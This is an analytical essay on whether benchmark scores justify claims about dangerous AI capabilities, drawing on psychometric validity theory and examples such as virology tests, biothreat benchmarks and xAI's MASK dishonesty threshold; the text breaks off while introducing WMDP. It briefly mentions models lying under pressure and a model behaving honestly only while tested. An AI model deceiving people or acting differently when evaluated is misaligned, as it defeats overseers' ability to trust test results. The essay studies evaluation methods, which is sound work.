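# What an evaluation report must show before it equates a benchmark with a dangerous capability

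## Benchmarks, dangerous capabilities and the meaning of validity

Developers of large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. They publish the results and their conclusions in evaluation reports, such as system cards. Outside evaluators write these reports too. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare models. The conclusions are usually about what a person could do with the model's help, which a benchmark score does not establish by itself.

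A developer might test a model with multiple-choice questions that describe a failed virology experiment and ask for the most likely cause. If the model scores higher than practising virologists, the developer may conclude that it could help a novice make a pathogen. Another developer, whose model scores below the virologists, may conclude that its model could not. Both are using answers to written questions to infer what would happen in a laboratory, without having observed any laboratory work.

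According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting with both legitimate and harmful uses, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The questions are hard enough that experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only part. Beam's developers used only that part, since 172 of the 279 questions need images, and they warn readers not to treat the result as performance on the whole test. The warning is sensible, but it addresses only the inference from part of the test to the whole, and it takes a much larger inference to conclude from a score that a model could help a novice produce a pathogen.

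The *hazard* is the set of routes, steps and conditions by which a stated harm could come about with a model's help. For a pathogen, it includes obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work, and noticing and correcting failures, so troubleshooting is only one part of it. A *threat model* describes who would cause the harm, with what resources, by what steps, and where a model would help. Here, the person causing the harm has no laboratory training and turns to the model when something goes wrong. A *dangerous capability* is what a model must be able to do to make the stated harm substantially easier to cause, and it varies with the threat model. For example, a model that answers experts' questions well may save a trained virologist a week but not help a beginner who doesn't know which question to ask.

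Developers' safety policies typically name a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and commit the developer to stronger safeguards, or to holding back a release, once a model reaches that threshold. Nobody can check the threshold directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, and benchmarks are among the cheapest kinds. A developer that reads too much into a high score restricts a model for little gain in safety, while reading too much into a low score may lead it to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Low scores are hard to rely on because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous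 task.

Legislators rely on the same inference. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by four of the same researchers, argues that high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results.

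### Validity as a property of an interpretation

People who build school and psychological tests have argued about this kind of inference for about a century. The American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement jointly publish Standards for testing, which define validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that testers need for a particular use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Shepard calls this a consensus definition, though it has opponents.

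Under this definition, no one can judge whether the virology test is valid until they know what its score is supposed to mean. Suppose a model scores 45%. This could mean that it would get about 45% on new questions from the same writers. A stronger interpretation is that it knows more about virology troubleshooting than most virologists, and a still stronger one is that it could help a novice produce a working pathogen. Each stronger interpretation of the same score needs more evidence to support it.

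Salaudeen and colleagues give an example from mathematics. If a system solves Olympiad problems, they think it reasonable to infer that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. They separate claims about a *criterion* from claims about a *construct*. A criterion, such as accuracy on the textbook questions, is an observable outcome outside the test against which evaluators can check its scores. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is a property that nobody can observe directly and that evaluators must infer from indicators. Evaluators could in principle observe whether a system helps a novice make a pathogen, but no responsible person will arrange this, so they have to treat such help as a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues also caution against discarding a benchmark because it fails to support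 the broadest claim, since it may still support a narrower one.

### From Cronbach and Meehl to Kane

Psychologists brought the idea of a construct into testing because they lacked criteria for some traits. In the early 1950s, they usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome such as later success in a job. This works when the outcome is what the tester cares about, but not for a trait like anxiety, which isn't identical to any single observable outcome. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to validate tests of such traits.

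In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough to show how well X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Choosing between these interpretations requires more findings. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Only the anxiety interpretation predicts this pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that ties a construct to observations, and to other constructs, a nomological network. They wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," meaning that evidence supports or undermines an interpretation of the scores within that network.

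They did not expect a single number for construct validity, but thought that data could sometimes set bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range even for a construct with a fairly clear definition.

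Whether a benchmark measures a dangerous capability depends more on how the capability is defined than on statistics. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. "Can assist with a biological weapon" is ambiguous in the same way. An evaluator who means "can explain a published method" and one who means "can get a beginner past a failed experiment" could correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same virology score.

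Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined the separate kinds of validity into one overall judgement about what scores mean and what actions they justify. This judgement also covers the social consequences of using the test. He wrote that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test itself. When one sort of evidence is out of reach, for instance because samples are too small or the criterion is contaminated, he argued that the other evidence must carry more weight and that the tester must still make a compelling argument. Pathogen benchmarks normally have no criterion to check their scores against.

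Messick's account gives testers a very long list of possible evidence but no obvious place to start. In a 2013 paper, Kane proposed starting with a written argument that sets out every inference and assumption leading from the test responses to the interpretation and then to the use. Validation means checking whether that argument is complete and its steps are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, and evidence for an interpretation does not by itself support a decision based on it. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides the argument into four inferences, which fit the virology case fairly well.

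| Inference | What it asserts in the virology case | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model's answers yield an accurate score | A faulty answer key |
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on other questions of this kind | Too few questions, or questions the model saw in training |
| Extrapolation | The model would give useful advice to a person in a laboratory | Real faults arrive without a list of possible answers |
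| Implications | The developer should add safeguards, or may release without them | A threshold in the wrong place, or a part of the hazard that nobody tested |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies the scheme to machine learning as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. For generalisation, the assumptions are familiar from statistics. The test items must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The average error on the test then estimates the expected error on new items from the same distribution.

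Even this first step is shaky for a virology test, because experts wrote the questions rather than drawing them at random from the failures that occur in laboratories. If the questions were a random sample, a model that got half of 107 text-only questions right would still have a 95% margin of error of nine to ten percentage points either way. And a perfect generalisation would only reach other questions of the same kind. The conditions do not justify extrapolating to a laboratory, which the claim about the novice depends on.

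### Borsboom's causal account

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity belongs to the test, not to interpretations of its scores. On this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, whatever evidence anyone has collected. Testers should therefore study how the attribute produces the scores and worry less about correlations with other attributes. In the virology case, they would ask whether models have something like troubleshooting ability and whether differences in it produce the differences in scores. If a model picks the right option because it is the longest, something other than that ability produced its score.

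Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, add that the consensus definition combines three separate questions: whether the test measures the attribute, whether we have good grounds to think so, and whether we ought to use it. Neither good measurement nor a good purpose can make up for the lack of the other. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, similarly objects that a single name covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it.

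Researchers have begun to apply the causal account to AI testing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies Borsboom's existence condition to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, which can measure a tendency to refuse such requests only if models have a single such tendency. Dangerous capabilities look like a harder case, because helping a novice probably takes knowledge, clear explanation and a sense of what the novice has left out, and there may be no single attribute behind all three. Borsboom and Wijsen admit that most educational tests have this problem, but they refuse to loosen the definition of validity because of it.

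Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Borsboom's account of what validity is and Kane's account of how to establish it as complementary. That seems right for evaluation reports. Their writers have to justify a claim, and often a decision, so they need the written argument Kane calls for. It is still worth asking Borsboom's question of whether the supposed capability produced the score, because a score can correlate with the right things even if it didn't.

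### The kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues list several kinds of validity, and five matter most for the virology example:

- *Content validity* is the extent to which the questions cover what the claim is about, here the virology that a novice would need.
- A test has *criterion validity* if its scores agree with an observable outcome outside it, such as how often novices who consult each model complete a harmless laboratory procedure.
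- *Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same construct, so that models which do well on one virology troubleshooting test do well on another.
- *Discriminant validity* is the ability to tell apart constructs that ought to be distinct, so that the virology ranking of models does not merely repeat their ranking in, say, contest mathematics.
- Results have *external validity* if they hold in other settings, for instance when a novice describes the failure in his own words and offers no options to choose from.

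None of these follows from a stable score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can produce the same result repeatedly while systematically covering too little of its construct. Readers also can't assume that someone has checked. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, nearly half of which were published with no reported validation.

The existing convergent and discriminant evidence is not encouraging. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed as strongly between concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within them, so a high virology score might reflect little that is specific to virology. However, few if any of the benchmarks have been validated,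 so a poor match between two of them doesn't show which one is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl encountered the same difficulty with psychiatrists' ratings, which were sometimes no better a measure than the test they were supposed to check.

### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick names two main threats to reading a score as a measure of a construct. One is *construct underrepresentation*, which means that the test leaves out part of the construct. The text-only virology questions leave out everything a person would have to judge from an image. The full test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, for good reason, but the claim may be partly about that material. A test's format can also leave out part of the construct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, but a novice with a failing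 experiment would presumably keep asking questions.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the score reflects something other than the construct. What Messick calls irrelevant easiness raises scores, because stray clues in the questions or familiarity with the material let someone answer correctly without the ability being tested. This could happen with a model that was trained on the virology questions. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when poor reading causes someone to fail a history test. A model that has the relevant knowledge but refuses to discuss viruses would also score low for a reason unrelated to that knowledge.

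Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment, and that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, a talent for explaining things patiently to beginners is irrelevant to a test of virology knowledge, but a test of help to novices should measure that talent, which a multiple-choice format leaves out.

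## Overlap, full coverage and coextension as three different claims

"This benchmark measures biological weapons risk" could mean that the benchmark tests some of the hazard (an *overlap claim*), that it tests all of the hazard or fairly represents all of it (a *coverage claim*), or that the two match exactly (a *coextension claim*). Each claim also has two readings. The *content reading* compares the benchmark's tasks with the hazard's tasks, and the *performance reading* compares the models that pass the benchmark with the models that have the dangerous capability. Evidence that supports a claim on one reading may not support it on the other.

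### Comparing tasks

Let B be the set of tasks in the benchmark and H the set of tasks that make up the hazard. Suppose H has ten tasks and B has six. Four of the tasks in B are also in H. The other two involve purifying a plant enzyme, which this hazard doesn't require.

| Claim | Condition | In the ten-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | At least one task is in both B and H | True |
| Relevance | Every task in B is also in H | False: 4 of 6 |
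| Coverage | Every task in H is also in B | False: 4 of 10 |
| Coextension | B and H contain the same tasks | False |

Relevance is therefore 4/6 and coverage is 4/10. Search engineers call these fractions precision and recall. One can change without the other. Dropping the two enzyme tasks raises relevance to 4/4 and leaves coverage at 4/10. Keeping them and adding one task for each of the six missing steps raises coverage to 10/10 and relevance to 10/12. Coextension requires both changes. In Messick's terms, incomplete coverage is construct underrepresentation, and incomplete relevance is one source of construct-irrelevant variance.

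A model that solves four of this benchmark's six tasks may have completed four steps of the hazard, or only two steps plus the two enzyme tasks. The benchmark doesn't test the other six steps, so the model might be able to complete anywhere from two to all ten.

Real hazards contain far more than ten tasks. A step such as "work out why the culture died" covers an indefinite number of situations, because cells, reagents and mistakes combine in so many ways. A benchmark is finite, so H will always contain tasks that B lacks, and every claim of full coverage is literally false. An evaluator can reasonably claim instead that the benchmark samples the hazard fairly, meaning that its writers chose tasks by a procedure that gave every kind of task in H a chance to appear, in proportion to its weight in the hazard. The model's score on B then estimates how well it would do across H. Coextension similarly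 becomes the claim that the benchmark samples the hazard fairly and contains no tasks from outside it.

If a benchmark samples H unfairly, its score can misstate the model's performance across the hazard. If H is divided into kinds of task with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the model's success rate on kind i is pᵢ, its performance across the hazard is Σ wᵢpᵢ. If the benchmark gives kind i a share bᵢ instead, the expected score is Σ bᵢpᵢ, which is wrong by Σ (bᵢ − wᵢ)pᵢ. For example, if the ten steps have equal weight, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on the four tested steps and 20% of the time on the rest, its performance across the hazard is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A benchmark with questions about only those four steps would give about 0.90. Adding more questions about the same four steps would make that score more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.48.

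Evaluators can reweight the results if a benchmark has too many questions of one kind, but reweighting can't make up for a kind of task that the benchmark leaves out. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so to cover that part of the hazard an evaluator needs either another test or an argument that performance on the included questions predicts performance on the excluded ones.

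Having experts write the questions doesn't ensure fair sampling either. Salaudeen and colleagues count expert authorship in favour of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but point out that its selection criteria may have excluded relevant topics or skewed the balance between subfields. They suggest checking this by systematically mapping the questions onto the field.

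### Comparing models

On the performance reading, it doesn't matter what the tasks are about. Let P be the set of models that pass the benchmark and C the set of models that have the dangerous capability. Passing is *sufficient* for the capability if every model in P is also in C, and *necessary* if every model in C is also in P. If both hold, P and C are the same set, which is coextension on this reading.

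In a hypothetical set of twenty models, eight pass the benchmark, ten have the capability, and seven do both. One model passes without having the capability, so passing is not sufficient for having it. Three models have the capability but fail, so passing is not necessary. The claim that passing and capability overlap is still true. Developers rely on sufficiency when they conclude from a high score that a model has the capability, and on necessity when they conclude from a low score that it doesn't.

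The two readings need different evidence. Biologists can check a content claim by comparing the questions with a description of the hazard, without running a model. To check a performance claim, evaluators need results from models and an independent way to tell which of those models have the capability. A claim can be true on one reading and false on the other, as two made-up benchmarks show.

The first benchmark consists of questions about failed beer fermentations. None of its tasks is part of the hazard, so on the content reading the two do not overlap. But suppose that one general skill, diagnosing a failed procedure from a beginner's description, determines both how well a model does on the beer questions and whether it could help a novice with a pathogen. If the pass mark is set correctly, the models that pass will be exactly those that have the capability. The comparison of 53 models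 described earlier gives this some support, because rankings on capability benchmarks for different concepts agreed as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same concept.

Some safety policies rely on a link of this kind. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* for developers whose models are far behind the most capable ones. Under this policy, one condition for believing a model safe is that it falls below a threshold of general capability. This inference requires only that no model could have the dangerous capability while scoring that low, so the tests need not include any hazardous tasks.

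The second benchmark contains exactly the ten steps of the hazard, so B and H are the same. Its pass mark is five. If a person can cause the harm only with help on all ten steps, a model that can do only nine passes without having the capability. If the grader also accepts only answers in a fixed format, a model that can do all ten steps but answers in ordinary prose fails despite having the capability. In both cases, P and C differ even though B and H are the same.

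An evaluation report can explain in detail how experts matched every question to a step in the hazardous task and still give readers no reason to think a model that scores below the pass mark lacks the capability.

### What a performance claim must specify

The claim "exactly the models that pass have the capability" is too vague to be true or false. It first needs a score threshold that defines passing. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context or the consequences of a wrong classification.

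The claim must also specify whether it covers only the models that someone tested, say twenty of them, all models on the market, or future models too. Among twenty tested models, the ones that pass the benchmark could be exactly the ones with the dangerous capability by coincidence. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about rival predicates that fit every observed case shows that such a match is weak evidence about the next model.

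Benchmark results also depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. A model may fail a task because of a bug that anyone could fix in an hour. METR (2024) separates such "spurious" failures from real ones, where no obvious fix exists and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill. It recommends that evaluators fix every spurious failure by counting the run as a success, patching it by hand, or repairing the cause and running the test again. For real failures, it recommends a good-faith effort to improve the model's performance on a separate set of development tasks. METR also recognises cases in between, where an easy fix for one task might cause problems on others. Two evaluators who handle these failures differently can disagree about whether the same model passes, even if they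 use the same questions and threshold.

A claim that a model "has the capability" is incomplete until it specifies a user. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and the users these refer to vary widely. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes has one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another for helping moderately resourced state programmes. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. A model meets Microsoft's "high" level if it gives a PhD-level expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person meaningful help with a known one. A model could easily have the capability for one of these users and lack it for another.

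The claim must also specify a date, because what counts as help depends on what people could already do. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Without that date, a model could drop below the threshold because older models and search engines had improved. Microsoft's lowest level has no such date. It includes models that respond only with information already public, and more becomes public every year.

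A fully specified claim might cover language models released before July 2026, tested with web search and with their refusals removed. The claim would be that such a model scores above 45% on the first version of the test if and only if it can enable a biology student without laboratory training to complete a certain harmless procedure within eight weeks, when the same student could not do so with only a search engine. An experiment could show this to be false. Extending the claim from the harmless procedure to a pathogen would require a further argument.

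### Criteria, constructs and "all and only"

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to work out what evidence a claim needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which evaluators can observe, or a construct, which evaluators can only infer. They then ask whether the claim is about what the test measured or something else. If it is about something else, they ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

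The evidence evaluators need depends on what they claim. Suppose they claim only that a model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately, and their evidence is its accuracy on GPQA. The test measures this ability directly, so they need only show that the questions cover the subject and, if the claim extends to other settings, that the result holds there. If the claim is instead about answering scientific questions in general, they should also show that GPQA scores predict that outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence that they do, and suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams. If the claim is about a construct such as general reasoning, evaluators must show all of this and also that the test measures reasoning rather than, for instance, memorised facts.

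xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) contains a claim that is easy to place in this scheme. The model, one of xAI's Grok series, answered 28.7% of the text-only virology questions correctly. Citing an expert score of 22.1% on the test, xAI concluded that the model "does exceed a human expert at troubleshooting wetlab virology experiments." The measurement is accuracy on written questions, but the conclusion is about troubleshooting experiments, so xAI needed evidence that the first predicts the second. Another result on the same page should have made it cautious. On BioLP-bench, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 19.9% and human experts 38.4%. Finding what will go wrong in a protocol and finding what went wrong in an experiment seem like closely related skills, yet the model came out ahead of the experts on one test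 and well behind them on the other.

Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a test captures all the components of a construct and only those components. This is very close to coextension on the content reading, with the components of a construct in place of the steps of a hazard. A test fails the "all" condition when it has what they call a coverage deficiency, and it fails the "only" condition when something irrelevant affects the scores. To check both conditions, evaluators need a list of the components and a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Salaudeen and colleagues say nobody has an explicit network for AI constructs, so for most dangerous capabilities evaluators can't yet judge with much confidence whether a test meets both conditions.

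Even a confident yes would not establish coextension on the performance reading, as the benchmark with the bad pass mark shows. The framework deals with performance mainly under criterion validity, where Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen's argument that a test can be valid for a use if it predicts the outcome reliably, even when nobody agrees on what it measures. The beer benchmark would qualify on these grounds. But here prediction means that models with higher scores tend to do better on the outcome. That can be true even if any threshold would misclassify many models, so it does not establish coextension, which allows no exceptions.

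### Coextension and sameness of meaning

Even if someone showed that exactly the models that pass a benchmark have the dangerous capability, passing would still be a different thing from having the capability. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine used the example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. Perhaps every creature with a heart has kidneys, and every creature with kidneys has a heart. The two phrases would then describe the same animals but differ in meaning. Biologists would have to examine animals to learn whether the two groups match, and a single species with only one of the organs would show that they don't.

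The difference matters when someone intervenes. Removing an animal's kidneys does not remove its heart. Similarly, a developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions until it passes without making it more useful to a novice, or train it to get those questions wrong without making it less useful. In either case, the coextension held for the models people had examined until someone acted on the score. Developers act on scores constantly, so they have more reason than biologists to expect exceptions.

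### Coextension by definition

Coextension can also be true by definition. In 1923, the psychologist E. G. Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test." If this is a definition, nobody can do well on the tests and lack intelligence, so no one needs to collect evidence that the two coincide. Boring meant it as a narrow starting point for discussing measurement, one that later research might allow psychologists to widen.

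In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it, a position that became known as operationalism. Length, for example, is what we find by laying a rigid rod end to end. Einstein had shown that physicists misunderstood simultaneity because they had never asked how anyone would determine that two distant events happened at once, and Bridgman wanted to keep them from making the same mistake with other concepts.

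Critics soon objected that if operations define concepts, two ways of measuring define two concepts. Bridgman accepted that length measured with rods and length measured with light signals were, strictly speaking, different, but most scientists want to say that both methods measure the same thing and that one may be more accurate. In the virology case, the full test and its text-only part would define two capabilities, so nobody could call the text-only part a less complete measure of the same capability.

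Another objection to operationalism is that no procedure specifies which of its details matter. Someone has to decide whether a different prompt or a different grader makes it a different operation, and they can't decide that without some idea of what the procedure is supposed to measure. Operationalism also implies that no test can be a bad measure of a capability, because if having the capability just means passing the test, then a model that memorised the answers has the capability.

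Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for attributes that nobody has defined operationally. An evaluator who defines a capability by a benchmark score can therefore skip construct validation, as long as the evaluator doesn't go on to use the capability's name in its ordinary sense.

### Risk limits stated as benchmark scores

Regulation gives developers some reason to define risk by a score. METR's collection quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities. A benchmark score is the easiest way to make the tiers measurable. METR notes that, unlike most developers, xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies.

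On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that set two numerical "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark had to be below 1 in 2. To limit biological and chemical misuse, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. MASK tests a tendency and the restricted queries test safeguards, so neither number measures a dangerous capability. But in both cases a score replaces a judgement about serious harm, which raises the same problem.

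MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, reproduces one item, in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the model's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model answers outside the role.

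Six days after publishing the framework, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, far above its limit. It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because the model was intended for coding and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4. The framework made no exception for coding models or for weaker ones. Once the score exceeded the limit, xAI went back to the ordinary meaning of risk. Its arguments may be reasonable, but they would make no sense if an acceptable risk of losing control simply meant a score below 50%.

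Stating the limit as a number did let anyone see that 71.9 is more than 50. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI make a related point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the policies of twelve developers and argue that explicit risk tolerances make it visible when a developer weakens its standards. They found that numerical capability or risk thresholds were rare. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on this criterion, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", which makes violations hard to detect.

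A stipulated limit can't establish a connection between the score and the harm. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had shown that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its stated tolerance. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk in question. The benchmark measures whether a model lies when instructed to support a conclusion, but the worry is about models that pursue their own goals, and such a model might well behave honestly during a test. The post also objects that the score would become less informative if xAI trained its models to lower it.

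The post is openly hostile, but its point about the size of the limit rests on arithmetic. An answer that isn't a lie may be a refusal or an evasion rather than an honest answer. Grok 2 lied on 63% of items, was honest on 14%, and gave evasions or similar responses on the other 23%. A model could therefore lie on 49% of items, give hardly any honest answers, and still meet xAI's limit.

The limit was incomplete even as a stipulation, because xAI's criterion specified neither a reasoning setting nor a version of the test. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), users can have that model skip its reasoning to get faster answers. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives the model a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without it, so the same model is below the limit in one setting and above it in the other. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section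 on "MASK-Rectified", a name which suggests that somebody thought the original test was inaccurate, which it couldn't be under a strict operational definition.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, found that xAI's thresholds covered a narrow range of risks and that xAI had not specified what mitigation would follow a breach. A score can show whether a developer has crossed a threshold, but the developer has to decide separately how to respond.

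xAI (2025) kept both limits in its revised framework of December 2025. The version that replaced it on 30 June 2026 names no benchmark and gives no numerical threshold (xAI, 2026). Evaluators are to check test results against other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to elicit harmful behaviour, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This is closer to what xAI had done with Grok Code Fast 1, and it allows the company to discount a benchmark that proves poor. However, if a future model lies on 71.9% of the items, outsiders will no longer be able to tell from that number whether xAI has broken its own policy.

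## Defining a hazard and mapping a benchmark onto it

To say how much of a hazard a benchmark tests, an evaluator needs a list of the hazard's parts and a record of which questions test which part. Psychologists call the work of producing and checking these *content validation*. The evaluator

1. fixes the threat model;
2. divides the hazard into components;
3. assigns each question to a component;
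4. asks independent experts to check the assignments;
5. looks in the resulting table for components with few questions or none.

Someone who writes the questions before dividing the hazard into parts will be tempted to choose parts that fit the questions. The finished table supports only claims made under the content reading.

### A coverage table for bacterial weapons

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these steps for attacks with bacteria. The researchers considered attackers ranging from a small extremist cell to a state. They drafted a breakdown of the hazard, asked ten biosecurity experts to look for missing or misconceived parts, and ended up with nine categories made up of 27 elements. For each element, the same experts listed the tasks that would be necessary or helpful to an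 attacker, producing 117 tasks in total. The researchers give the full list only to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task. The researchers cut the 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing duplicates and any questions that nobody could understand, that were easy to answer without an AI model, or that were about terrorism in general.

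| Category | Tasks | Questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Choice of agent | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponisation | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Operational security | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
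| Total | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

Every category has questions, but attack enhancement and operational security (avoiding discovery) have about half as many per task as the rest. This is probably partly because the researchers set aside general questions, such as which means of covert communication are best, for other benchmarks. An attacker would still need the answers to those questions, so an evaluator who used only this set would have to either say that it leaves out general operational knowledge or add questions on that knowledge from elsewhere.

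A gap does little damage to a claim about what a model adds if researchers removed the questions about a step because anyone can look up how to do it. The gaps in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can design harmful mutations, are harder to dismiss. It takes eight risk categories from policy documents such as the EU's AI Act, but includes a task only if databases of measured mutation effects contain good enough data to score the answers. There is no obvious reason why the tasks with good data should matter most. A table of the remaining tasks would not show what this filter removed, so evaluators should record the reason for each gap as well as its size.

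The table also lets evaluators report results by component. Ackerman and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions, divided into ten groups of ten. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five, for a total of 50. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the second model is somewhat more dangerous, and would not see that all its correct answers came from half the subject.

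The weakest part of the project is the independent check. The table lists each question under the task its writer intended it for, and the ten experts who, in the researchers' words, "contributed to and validated" the scheme were reviewing something they had helped to make. In a stricter check, experts from outside the project would sort the finished questions into tasks without seeing the labels. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 questions, when chance alone would make them agree on about 20. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75. A low kappa would mean that the counts in the table depend heavily on who did the sorting.

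The 1,361 questions also came before the final benchmark. The next stage of the project, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation* (2025), selected 1,010 final prompts. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) then tested one model on these prompts, with people judging its answers. The selection favoured prompts that would reveal help beyond what an attacker already has, and it may have cut some categories more than others, so an evaluation report needs a table of the prompts that the evaluators used.

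### What WMDP's authors meant by "proxy"

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already tried to map questions onto a hazard. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions were meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods of *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge.

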